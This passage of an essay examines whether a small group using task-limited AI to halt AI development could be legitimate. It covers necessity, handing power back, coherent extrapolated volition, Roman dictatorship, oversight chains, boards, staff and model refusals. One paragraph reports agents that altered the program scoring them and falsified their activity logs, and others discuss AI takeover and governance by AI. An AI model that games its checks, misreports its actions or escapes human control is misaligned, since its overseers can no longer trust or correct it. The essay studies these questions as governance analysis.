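| Better judgement | None, as nobody can follow secret instructions | On matters it judges better | On matters it judges better | For specific warnings that people can trust |
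| Rules all could accept | None | At home, under its constitution | At home, within its authorisation | Only under emergency rules made beforehand |
| Democratic procedure | None | At home | At home, within its authorisation | None |
| Best results | If no alternative would do better | If no alternative would do better | If no alternative would do better | If no alternative would do better |
| Non-domination | None | At home, if citizens share control | At home, if citizens can control the company | None |

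Only the outcome-based account supports the secret experts. A right to act has to exist before the act, so their later success can't create it, even though it makes people want to excuse them. Suppose ten groups had equally good evidence and motives, and two of them started a war by mistake. If success gave the right, the eight lucky groups had it when they acted and the other two didn't, although all ten knew the same things. Arneson's account can avoid this result by judging a group by the outcomes it could expect instead of the actual outcomes, but then the experts' success no longer helps their case.

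Estlund calls rule by the wise "epistocracy" and, in a paper on the subject, treats it as a serious but not fatal challenge to democracy. Fabienne Peter, who wrote the encyclopedia entry on legitimacy, argues that expert knowledge often does not settle political decisions, and a ten-year halt would involve many such decisions. The experts might hope that people would approve afterwards. A later vote could authorise whatever they did next, but people would be voting while the experts still had control.

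The elected government has a much better claim over its own companies, but its claim over foreign ones is weak. An American government, for example, answers to about 4 per cent of the world's people. The philosopher Arash Abizadeh similarly argues that because border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, both should have a say in them. Shutting down a Nairobi company's data centre also goes further than the effects governments routinely have on foreigners. A change in interest rates, for instance, leaves the company free to decide how to respond, whereas a shutdown makes the decision for it.

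There is no world electorate to authorise a halt, so requiring global democracy might rule out every version. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a more modest test for international institutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an institution passes if it doesn't contribute to grave injustices, if no obvious alternative would do better, and if it follows its own rules and procedures. An international body with a published treaty might pass this test. A government that controlled the switch alone would struggle to pass if a treaty were available, since that would be an obvious alternative.

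The company can't have more authority abroad than the legislature that authorised it, because nobody can give away a right they don't have. At home, its authority depends on what the law covers. A law that lets a company design a chip meter does not let it build an off-switch. Bounded tasks make such a law easy to stretch, since each new task can look like a small continuation of the last. Voters can remove legislators but not the company's board members. One advantage the company has over a secretive government is that courts and competitors can read the published law to see what it may do.

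### Whether necessity can replace authority

The emergency group doesn't claim that anyone chose it. It resembles a hiker caught in a blizzard who can't reach the owner of a locked cabin, breaks one window to get in, and later pays for it. Law and ordinary morality often excuse such acts, usually if the danger is imminent, there is no acceptable alternative, the harm is proportionate to the danger, and the person answers for it afterwards.

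A group directing a decisive sequence would struggle to justify acting alone on the grounds that a threat is imminent. Designing a meter, putting it into millions of chips and drafting a treaty would probably take many months, even with very capable AI, so the group would have time to ask for consent. Its defenders could reply that a threat should count as imminent once the group reaches the last moment when action can still work. If factories need two years to produce enough metered chips, the group can't wait until a dangerous AI is a week away.

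This reply is a good reason for the group to start early, but it doesn't justify starting without asking the legislature. Suppose the whole sequence takes 24 months and the legislature needs nine months to decide. The group could ask on the first day and continue with mapping and design while it waited, so asking would not delay it. Only the sixth step might be an emergency, for instance if a rival were days from releasing something catastrophic.

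The group also has to show that it had no alternative, which it can't do if it never asked a government to act. Yudkowsky expects that governments will not act in time, but the group could test that forecast by asking. A public hearing might warn rivals, who could then hide their chips, but a request to a closed committee or a court would be much less likely to do so. If a government hears the evidence and refuses, it was able to decide in time, and a group that goes ahead is overruling it.

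Proportionality distinguishes a single use of the switch from a general halt. The hiker may shelter in the cabin until the storm passes but doesn't come to own it. Shutting down a single data centre that is about to run a catastrophic AI could be proportionate. A ten-year ban would also restrict companies that posed no immediate danger, and would probably outlast the emergency that excused it.

A planned sequence can most easily meet the condition of later review, because the group can arrange in advance for a court to hold a copy of every instruction the group gives the AI. But the review could still fail if the judges and police use metered chips, because the group can switch those chips off.

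A group that helped cause an emergency has a weaker excuse for what it does in response. An AI company that raced to the frontier helped create the shortage of time it uses to justify its actions. The company should still try to prevent a disaster, just as someone who starts a fire should help put it out, but its part in causing the emergency is a reason not to let it decide alone what the emergency permits.

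The best academic defence of emergency power concerns climate change. *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (Mittiga 2021) argues that legitimacy depends partly on a government's ability to keep people safe. Safety usually goes together with democracy and rights, but it can conflict with them in an emergency, as it did when governments restricted movement during COVID-19. Mittiga concludes that a grave enough climate threat may require authoritarian power. *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe* (Brinkmann 2025), a review of his later book, summarises the book's central concern as the "loss of the conditions that make justice and political stability possible", which human extinction would certainly cause.

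Mittiga's argument helps a government more than a private group, because it concerns how far an existing authority may go, not who may become one. He also argues that people who don't want authoritarian power to become legitimate should prevent the crises that only such power could resolve. This counts against a long secret plan, because a group that foresees an emergency years ahead has a reason to warn others during those years.

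ZNetwork's *eco authoritarianism or real upgraded democracy*, a reply to Mittiga, disputes his diagnosis. It argues that Western states have failed on climate because they are not democratic enough, so they need more democracy. If governments are slow to restrain AI companies because of those companies' influence, giving one of the companies more power would make the problem worse.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general form of the hard case, in which the threat to life is enormous, the evidence for what to do is robust enough, and the democratic process is failing. Extinction would meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because researchers disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and even those who expect one disagree about what would prevent it. Necessity might excuse a single, limited use of the switch by a group that had asked for a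 decision and received none, but it does not excuse two years of secret preparation.

### Whether "legitimate" is just a way of objecting

Some people distrust the word "legitimate". When Critch wrote about "legitimate" global regulation in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, a commenter said the word made him think of a class of institutional managers who use it as a "status club" against anything they dislike. He gave the example of a COVID-19 test developed in 2020. People might object that the test doesn't work, that it has bad side effects, that the FDA hasn't approved it, or that the developer's boss won't allow it. He said that calling the test illegitimate is a "conceptual smudge" that blends these complaints as if each implied the others. Critch called this his favourite piece of feedback on the piece and replaced the phrase with one about a "broader base of consensual actors".

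The commenter was right about how people use the word "legitimate". Simmons lists several senses besides his own, including international recognition, long stability and obedience to a country's own laws. A big company could exploit the confusion by calling a small rival's safety tool illegitimate when it means only that no regulator has approved the tool yet.

Established AI companies can use other words to the same effect. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan, who studies technology and culture at University College Cork, argues that AI companies' warnings about superintelligence cast them as "reluctant guardians". He thinks this role conveniently calls for huge investment, little regulation and a few people making the decisions. He may be right, but that doesn't make the warnings false. MIRI, which sells no AI, gives a more alarming warning and asks governments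 to shut down the companies' most advanced work.

People might make five separate complaints about a directing group: that its plan won't work, that it will hurt bystanders, that it is against the law, that nobody asked those affected, or that nobody could refuse. The last two can be true even if the plan is effective, harmless and legal. They don't apply to the COVID-19 test, because a person who doesn't want the test needn't buy it, but the owner of a data centre can't decline the group's off-switch. Simmons's insurance company would face the same complaint if it enrolled people by force.

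### Whether anyone has authorised the AI companies

Critics also make this complaint about today's AI companies, none of which has an off-switch yet. In an *Indian Express* column, the researchers Sharma and Monalisa discuss Jacob Coxon, who worked on AI training at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, then resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". They ask who can require a pause, and why the answer should depend mainly on the judgement of firms that gain by moving first. Citizens can vote governments out and challenge laws in court, but they cannot see inside these companies and have little influence over them.

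Garrison Lovely makes the point more bluntly in his newsletter, Obsolete: "No one voted for this". He was responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, after Axios reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei denied believing that people should "surrender human free will" to AI systems, a stronger view than Axios had reported, and said he constantly stressed in his writing the need for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. Lovely replied that any such process would have to begin by deciding whether to build the technology at all, and that Amodei had already made that choice for everyone.

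Amodei has described democratic control in several ways. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic's AI should behave, but that he wouldn't do this today because legislation is so slow. In September 2026 he wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". When a CBS interviewer asked that month whether he would give the technology up to the government, he said he would give it up to "the right combination of governments", and then spoke of oversight or joint governance, which would take years to arrange. He opposed control by a single government because he thought it could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could.

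The last of these answers is good, and it fits what most of the accounts imply about an elected government that directs a sequence against everyone else. The remark about slow legislatures is an argument from necessity and has the same weakness. Lovely notes that Amodei thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive within about a year, while joint governance would take years. If both estimates are right, the AI will arrive before the means to control it jointly. Anthropic has had time to ask, since it has worked towards such systems for years.

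Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles in Claude's constitution. Lovely criticizes the exercise because the company decides whether and how to use the answers, and because it asked people how to adjust the technology, not whether it should exist. This is a serious objection on Pettit's account, because people who can only advise a power do not control it. Altman's 2015 idea for OpenAI, a nonprofit through which the technology would belong to the world, had a similar gap, since ownership is a weak safeguard if the owners can't direct the nonprofit.

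Companies could also answer Lovely by pointing out that elected legislatures can ban or restrict AI development whenever they like, and that nobody held a referendum on cars or the internet either. He also offers no polling for his claim that the public would vote against the technology. The lack of a ban does give companies some permission, at least in their own countries. But it is the same permission any firm has to make and sell a product, which customers can decline and courts can deal with if it injures someone. Neither protection works against a risk of extinction, because people can't opt out of it and no courts would remain if it happened.

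Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has written that AI is "anti-democratic" because it needs so much capital. Amodei has offered to share control with the right combination of governments, which is more than most companies offer, but Anthropic would still decide which combination is right and when to share control.

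## Whether the group could give its power back

A common reply to the complaint that nobody chose the directing group is that the group will hold its power only for a while. Amodei's offer to share control at some later date is one version of this reply. Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, set it out in some detail in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). When he said that someone would probably have to carry out a pivotal act, people often asked whether so few should control so much.

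Soares would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to steer the arrival of AGI. Since none exists, and he expects committees to do badly, he thinks whoever is in a position to prevent a catastrophe should do it. But he thinks it morally imperative that those people do not decide directly how the future goes. In his view, they should use their AI to end the acute risk period, make no lasting decisions before it ends, and pass the larger questions to a process that leaves room for moral views to change. Such questions might include whether software copies of people should have rights, or who may use the resources of other planets.

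He asks readers to imagine that the ancient Romans had fixed their own morals forever. Any society that did the same today would make a similar mistake, so he also rejects an immediate, binding vote of all humanity on every aspect of the future.

Soares is fairly confident that the handover would go well if the world got that far, because people who no longer feared imminent disaster could take as long as they needed to study the options. He also argues that anyone who aligns an AI well enough to end the danger has shown unusual competence and good sense, and that such people tend to be willing to give up control. As far as he knows, every serious alignment researcher is trying to avoid deciding the future for everyone else.

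Soares's evidence about researchers would be more reassuring if researchers were likely to be in charge. In nonplus's estimates, most of the chance that a tiny group ends up controlling the future comes from scenarios involving heads of government, and a president who doesn't meet Soares's standard can still employ people who do. The researchers Soares described in 2022 also did not yet have such power, so their good intentions were untested.

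### Two processes that could receive the larger questions

Yudkowsky proposed the more technical process in his 2004 paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an AI built on this idea would do what people now alive would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did, and understood and controlled themselves better. For example, a father might demand antibiotics for his daughter's cold because he wants her to be healthy. If he knew that antibiotics don't work on viruses, he would stop wanting them.

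The AI would act only on "coherent" wishes, meaning those that most people would share after this imagined improvement. Nearly everyone would presumably still want to stay alive, for example. Where the improved people would still disagree, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to keep acceptable options open rather than choose for them, according to a wiki entry on *coherent extrapolated volition*.

Yudkowsky considers extrapolated volition far too difficult to attempt with a project's first very capable AI. He would start with a task-limited AI and a pivotal act, and people could agree beforehand to attempt extrapolated volition afterwards. The later system would be a sovereign in Bostrom's sense. A group that followed this route would use the limited AI to gain time to learn how to build the kind of AI it had at first avoided.

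In the long reflection, which the philosopher Toby Ord describes in *The Precipice* (2020), humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low level and keep it there. It would then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, discussing what kind of future is best before doing anything irrevocable, while most people went on with their ordinary lives. Soares would prefer a short reflection if that is enough, and suggests that aligned AI systems or people running as software could do much of the thinking quickly.

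Speed would exclude people, though. If the fifty software researchers in Arbital's example did almost two centuries of moral philosophy in a week, the other eight billion people could read the conclusions but could hardly have taken part in reaching them.

### Whether any procedure is neutral

A commenter on Soares's post called its central claim "literally false", arguing that different people's values would not all converge after enough reflection and that no neutral procedure exists for working out where they would settle. The commenter compared these values to train lines that share a track up to a certain station and then separate. People with different principles agree on most everyday moral questions, which lie on the shared stretch. Questions about the far future lie beyond it, and agreement on the everyday questions doesn't determine which branch is the right one to follow.

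The designers would also have to decide how to extrapolate people's wishes. If the AI predicted those wishes by modelling how people would react to extreme experiences, it might make changes to human life that nobody would accept today. Even Arbital's definition involves a choice. It starts from people now alive, so future generations and animals count only as far as living people care about them.

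A defender of Soares answered that Soares wanted the AI's operators not to favour their own present values over everyone else's, or over those that later generations might develop, and that Soares had never asked for a procedure free of human values. The defender expected people to agree about grave matters such as slavery, and thought they could settle matters of taste by living differently, since the universe has room for many kinds of life. The defender guessed that designers would face few or no arbitrary choices on the questions with the highest stakes, but called this an open empirical question.

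The critic thought some procedures were much better than others despite the lack of neutrality, and that people could choose a good one while admitting that the choice reflected their own values. This position is reasonable for a philosopher but difficult for a directing group, because outsiders may not share the group's values.

The outcome of even a simple vote can depend on who picks the procedure. Suppose 100 delegates must decide what happens when the ten-year halt ends. Forty want companies to resume training, 35 want a permanent halt, and 25 want a single international laboratory to take over. The first two camps both rank the laboratory second, and the laboratory's supporters prefer a permanent halt to letting companies resume.

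| Voting rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Most first choices wins | Companies resume, with 40 votes |
| Run-off between the top two | Permanent halt, by 60 to 40 |
| Winner must beat each rival one to one | International laboratory, by 60 to 40 and 65 to 35 |

Every delegate's ballot counts equally under all three rules. But in the earlier example the group's AI predicts how each government will respond to a treaty, and it could presumably predict these ballots too. The group could then choose the outcome by choosing the rule. The group would lose most of this influence if it had to fix the rule before anyone could predict the ballots, although whoever picked the delegates and wrote the options would still have considerable influence.

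### Power that cannot simply lapse

Soares's plan depends on the acute risk period ending. In the example, it stays over only while somebody checks the meters and can switch off the chips of anyone who cheats. If the group resigned without replacing itself, other projects could start training again immediately. Even if researchers solved alignment during the ten years, a careless company could ignore the solution, and a malicious one could build a dangerous AI on purpose. The group would have to hand enforcement to someone else, and that power would still be dominating no matter who held it.

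Enforcing a halt would also have permanent effects. If someone dies six years into the halt from a disease that a larger AI might have cured, the group can't reverse that death by lifting the halt later.

Soares's supporters could reply that stopping dangerous training runs and choosing humanity's future are different powers, and that the group could give up the second on the first day. A port inspector who turns away nerve gas doesn't control the country's trade. The reply is good, and a public rule about which training runs are dangerous would strengthen it. But if aligned AI systems are to help people reflect on humanity's future, whoever decides which systems are safe to train also decides what help people get.

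The group could not give back all of its power. It could publish its map, hand over the keys to the off-switch and delete its AI, but outsiders would struggle to confirm that no copy remained, and the members would still know how they had built everything.

### Why a promise is not enough

The group may sincerely promise to hand over its power and still not do so. A promise is credible if the person who made it will either want to keep it or be unable to break it when the time comes. Let *h* be the value to the group of handing over its power, *k* the value of keeping it, and *c* the loss the group would suffer for breaking its promise. The group will hand over its power only if *h* is at least *k* − *c*.

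The penalty for refusing to give up power, *c*, is large for most officials. A minister who refuses to leave office loses her staff, her salary and probably her liberty. For a group that can switch off police computers, *c* may be close to zero. Whether the group gives up power then depends only on whether its members prefer handing over to staying.

The members might have unselfish reasons for staying in power. *k* includes everything they care about, and they might sincerely believe the danger hasn't quite passed, or that the people due to take over are careless. They might be right, since a premature handover could cause the catastrophe the halt was meant to prevent. Outsiders couldn't easily tell such concerns from excuses.

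Some groups would also keep power because they feared prosecution. Necessity can excuse a group that acts without authority only if the group answers for it afterwards, so the members would be handing power to the people who might put them on trial. An amnesty would raise *h*, but the new authorities would have a commitment problem of their own, because they could later go back on it. Augusto Pinochet gave up Chile's presidency in 1990 with an amnesty law in place, and later became a senator for life. British police arrested him in 1998, and Chile's courts removed his immunity two years later. His case gives future rulers with something to hide a reason to distrust such protections.

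Soares's answer amounts to saying that the right people would put a high value on handing over power. Such people exist. George Washington resigned his command to Congress in 1783, after winning a war. But Congress already existed and had appointed him, and he didn't have to wait ten years for it to be ready. Suppose a group has a 95 per cent chance each year of staying willing to hand over, and never becomes willing again once it stops. The chance that it is still willing after ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If some groups are much more steadfast than others, the average chance would be somewhat higher, but nobody could tell at the start which kind of group they had.

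### The Roman dictatorship

For about three centuries, if the traditional dates are right, the Roman Republic gave individuals enormous power and got it back. In an emergency, one of the two consuls, the elected heads of government, named someone else dictator, usually on the Senate's advice. The dictator was given a particular task, such as fighting a war, holding elections or driving a ritual nail into a temple wall. Custom required him to resign when he finished it, or after six months at the latest. The Roman historian Livy says Cincinnatus left his farm, won a war and resigned on the sixteenth day. The office resembled a bounded task given to an AI, except that a person carried it out.

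In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), a study of how modern democracies govern in a crisis, the political scientist Clinton Rossiter started from Rome and proposed a list of tests for emergency power. The people who will hold the power should not decide when the emergency begins or ends. Nobody should grant the power without specific provisions for ending it, and the measures taken under it should not be permanent in character or effect. A group that acts alone fails the first of these tests, because it decides for itself when the emergency begins and ends.

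Sulla and Caesar broke the Roman rules for dictators. In 82 BC, after Sulla's army had taken Rome and both consuls had died, a new law made him dictator to reorganise the state, with no time limit. Caesar held the office for eleven days in 49 BC, received it for ten years in 46 BC, and for life in 44 BC. A group of senators killed him soon afterwards, and Mark Antony had the office abolished.

Sulla did resign, although nobody could have forced him to. This somewhat supports Soares's hope, but by then Sulla had rewritten the constitution and had many of his enemies killed, and ambitious commanders had seen that an army could take Rome.

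Niccolò Machiavelli, writing in the sixteenth century, thought the Roman dictatorship was harmless as an office and that Caesar would have taken power under another title if it hadn't existed. He considered the early dictators safe because their terms were short, their tasks were narrow, and they could not abolish the Senate or the other offices of state. Historians often add that by Sulla's time soldiers depended on their generals for land and money, which made them more willing to follow those generals against the Republic. The dictator's six-month limit worked only if enough people stopped obeying him when it ended. A time limit on the group's power could fail in the same way if its AI obeys whoever holds the password.

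### Which features a directing group could copy

The simplest feature to copy is appointment by someone outside the group for a stated task and term. This does little unless the AI system also refuses instructions from anyone whose authority has expired. A task-limited AI could do this by checking a date and a signature, without judging its operators' motives, as long as the group could not reset the clock.

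The group's control over its results could also expire. The group could design its metered chips to obey a switch-off command only if it is signed with a digital key that expires after two years. After that, the chips would ignore the group's switch-off commands unless a separate body issued a new key. If instead the chips stopped working every two years unless the group renewed them, the group would become more powerful, because it could cut people off by doing nothing. Independent engineers would also have to inspect the chips for a hidden second switch.

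An expiry date on a power is weak if the holder can extend it. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. Under Rossiter's test, a separate body would have to decide on renewal. That body could still refuse for bad reasons, and a real danger could then return.

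The group could also name its successor at the start. To be able to demand the handover, the successor would need its own staff, copies of the records and trained operators, and it should run practice handovers during the halt. The successor might become corrupt or cease to exist within ten years, so the founding document would need a procedure for replacing it that the group doesn't control.

The most reliable safeguard is to withhold power from the group in the first place. An international body could hold the keys to the off-switch from the day the factory makes the first chip, while the group does the engineering and gives advice. Nobody would then have to rely on the group's promise to hand over the switch, though the group would still have its AI. Whether several keyholders should have to agree before anyone uses the switch is a separate question about sharing control.

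In the formula, expiring results and keys held elsewhere lower *k*, and a successor with working means of its own raises *c*. These arrangements have to be in place before the switch works, while the group still needs factories, governments and customs officers to cooperate. Outsiders can therefore test a group's sincerity before they install the chips by asking it to build the handover into the design. A group that means to hand over power later loses little by agreeing, so a refusal is a reason to doubt it.

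### Whether AI should receive some of the power

Giving power back requires someone to receive it, and in November 2026 AI companies argued publicly over whether some of it should go to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report that Amodei disputed, cited unnamed people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, who said some employees had come to agree that such a handover will happen safely, and in many cases should. The supporters' reasoning resembles Raz's account of authority. They argue that once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less, and they extend this to preventing disasters and curing disease. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

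Amodei wrote in his denial, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, that the argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", even if autocrats made better decisions. He distinguished governing from finishing a job such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He had mixed views on AI finishing such jobs, and wanted limits on AI systems building their own successors. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found this consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements as far as he knew them. Axios said it stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

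Both accounts could be true, since one concerns the opinions of some employees and the other the chief executive's stated position. Mills also cites Amodei's remark in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people will want to turn decisions over to AI. The remark fits his distinction if it refers to steering a car. The distinction is harder to apply to a decisive sequence, because designing a chip meter and planning its production are both jobs, yet together they can determine who may build AI. If the AI also chose the jobs, it would be governing even though no single job looked like government.

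Sam Altman called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". He and Greg Brockman then argued, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, for limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises their warning that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using such language as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" while building much the same products. Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know a handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not building superintelligent AI.

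Giving authority to an AI would remove the problem of human rulers who refuse to leave, but people might have no way to remove the AI. This applies even to an AI built on coherent extrapolated volition, which would try to do what people would want. If its designers made a mistake in the extrapolation, the people living under it might be unable to correct the mistake. Soares's rule is that the group should decide nothing lasting while the danger continues, so such a handover could come only after the reflection, and only if the reflection led to that conclusion.

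## Who oversees the people giving the orders

Anyone who can make a directing group hand over its power, or keep it from misusing that power in the meantime, is powerful too and may also need oversight. If a ministry can shut down an AI company's work, a court may have to restrain the ministry, and someone has to deal with a judge who takes bribes. Writers on politics often describe this problem by quoting the Roman poet Juvenal, who asked who will guard the guards themselves.

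### Whether the chain of overseers has an end

In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) compared Juvenal's question with a passage in Plato's *Republic* where Glaucon calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz thought anyone who read a newspaper could see that officials do need oversight. But he did not share Juvenal's despair. If every guard needed another guard, the chain would never end and nobody could enforce any rule, yet many rules work tolerably well.

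Hurwicz explains this by separating the game that the rules describe from the game people actually play, in which they can also cheat. Enforcement succeeds if each player prefers some honest move to cheating, so the guards can behave well without being good people. That preference depends on what others do, because a person who normally obeys the law may stop when everyone else breaks it.

The chain can end in several places. Some devices need no guard, such as spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit. Some people, whom Hurwicz calls intervenors, have both the integrity to refuse bribes and the power to discourage others from taking them. Voters can also be the last guardians. If elected officials supervise a corrupt police force, the threat of being voted out gives them a reason to clean it up. Ambition can help too, as in Hurwicz's example of an agency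 whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher officials ran a sting that led to arrests and advanced their own careers.

Hurwicz also imagines three guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches both the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Three people are enough if being watched makes a person behave honestly, but Hurwicz assumes this without showing how to achieve it. If the three agree to split the treasure, watching one another won't protect it.

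A directing group is especially hard to deter because it may become able to escape punishment. Suppose it gains *G* by breaking a rule. Overseers notice with probability *D*, can then punish it with probability *S*, and impose a penalty of *L*. The threat of punishment deters the group only if *G* is less than *D* × *S* × *L*. If *G* is 10, *L* is 100 and *D* is 0.5, an ordinary official, for whom *S* is 1, expects to lose 50 and obeys. For a group that can switch off the police's computers, *S* might be 0.05, and the expected loss falls to 2.5. Perfect detection would raise it only to 5, so the group would still gain by breaking the rule. Overseers therefore need to be able to stop the group before it becomes too powerful to stop.

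Voters are also weaker guardians here than in Hurwicz's examples. He assumes that they vote freely, but they could hardly do so in Hadshar's scenario, where oligarchs keep elections while shaping what people believe. Most people affected by a worldwide sequence of AI tasks also have no vote over the group directing it.

### What an overseer has to be able to do

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, turn the general problem into questions that an organisation can answer in public. By control they mean that identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while this can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to do so. The right to warn, audit or publish is not control in this sense. They ask:

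- who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes;
- who outside it checks the decision, and what they can do when they disagree;
- what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

They accept only answers that contain a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that people have used or tested under independent observation. If an organisation has never stopped anything, they would rather it said so than described a process. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea, and they admit that the theories they draw on don't prove it would work. But the questions separate the power to look from the power to stop, which companies often conflate when they promise oversight.

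Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to publish how long it took to build a system and how long an independent team took to complete a predefined review, to show whether checking keeps pace. They are concerned about "review debt", meaning that a company starts the next stage before anyone has settled serious questions about the last one. They don't claim that reviewing must be quicker than building.

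The debt can grow quickly in a sequence of bounded tasks. Suppose an AI finishes a task every two days and one independent team needs five days to review each result. After 30 days the group has 15 results and the team has finished five reviews. If the group has to wait for each review before starting the next task, the 15 tasks take 105 days. If it can start new tasks right away but must wait for the reviews before using the results, the last review ends on day 77, 47 days after the last task. The faster rule works for the design of a chip meter, which does nothing until a factory builds it. It works badly for a map of other people's data centres, because the group can't forget what it has read.

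Rosenbacke and colleagues ask about individual decisions, but every task in a decisive sequence can pass its own review. The test must therefore also cover whether the overseer sees all the tasks together.

Their proposed register of AI agents is part of the remedy. It would give each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs, and an expiry date. A separate system would record what the agent did, because in the July 2026 incident OpenAI's agents altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. An overseer of a decisive sequence would also need a record of every instruction and of who received the results, and would have to read the entries together. The overseer could check for missing tasks by comparing the computing time in the record with the time the chips had run.

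The same incident illustrates how hard it is to infer the overall picture from its parts. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July, even though they had full access and no colleagues were trying to mislead them. A directing group might record innocent purposes in the register to mislead the overseer, or because it had not yet formed its plan. The overseer therefore needs the right to reopen an old approval when a later task reveals what the earlier one was for.

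### Checks inside the organisation

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022; drafted in 2017) makes MIRI's requirement of "trustworthy command" more concrete. In a project that is adequate by Yudkowsky's standard, the final governing board accepts that technical leaders have the means ready to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decides to give the AI away.

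The technical leaders can stop the board immediately with the erase button, but nobody in the project can stop the technical leaders. In Yudkowsky's best case, no local authority might step in and undo the safety measures, so he treats outside authorities mainly as a hazard. That makes sense if the greatest danger is a reckless board that doesn't understand the technology, but it offers no protection if the technical leaders themselves misuse the AI.

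#### Boards and trusts

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had full legal authority over the chief executive, Sam Altman, because the company's nonprofit parent controlled the business. The votes of four board members were enough to dismiss him. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs, and Altman returned. The board couldn't make its decision hold against the staff and Microsoft. It also saw little of the company's work. Helen Toner, who voted for the dismissal, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

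The episode doesn't show that the board was right, and the board had given the staff very little explanation. Overseers who can't explain an order to stop to the people who must carry it out may be unable to enforce it, and a decisive sequence might be too secret to explain.

OpenAI has since changed its structure. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general accepted in October 2025, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's board, can order the company to halt the release of a model. But a directing group that uses its AI privately never needs to release it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their own models internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next system and gradually use it to consolidate power.

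Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it choose some of Anthropic's board members, and the company designed the arrangement so that the trust would eventually choose a majority. The trustees could therefore change who runs the company, but this would take time, and they have no direct say over any particular task. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

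In Hurwicz's terms, the trustees watch the board and the stockholders watch the trustees, and nobody outside the company takes part. Many stockholders want the company to grow, so they are more likely to act against trustees who are too cautious than against trustees who are too lenient.

#### Staff

Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line, and nobody may punish the worker for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the same protection for people who object to a decision at an AI company. They would keep objectors' names from the public and record each objection before the decision, so that it could still affect the outcome.

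Staff at the leading companies can object, but they cannot necessarily stop the work. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and he kept his job. James Görgen's commentary *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees warned managers months before the Hugging Face hack that nobody was monitoring new models adequately during tests. Managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. If the report is accurate, these employees saw the problem but had no way to stop the tests.

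The law protects some people who take a warning outside their company. Since January 2026, California has barred the largest AI developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve an AI helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

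A directing group whose AI obeys perfectly could gain great power without creating any of these kinds of risk. General whistleblowing law might still protect an engineer who revealed the group's plan, if the plan was illegal. But each task in a decisive sequence may be lawful, and the engineer may know about only one.

Staff have the most power when they act together, as they did in 2023 when they reversed the board's decision and restored the chief executive. This power belongs to people whom the company can't yet replace.

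#### Models that refuse

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, instructs the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude is supposed to consider whether those seeking power are using a fair process, are acting openly, and can be held to account by courts, elections or a free press. The constitution bans some kinds of help outright, including help with seizing extreme and illegitimate control over society, but this ban applies only when Claude knows or thinks it quite likely that it is giving such help. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

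These rules could stop a crude attempt. A model could refuse to plan how to surround a parliament, and thousands of copies would refuse at the same time. The rules fail when the model sees only one harmless part of a plan, such as designing a chip meter. An AI that refused everything that might one day help someone gain power would be useless for engineering.
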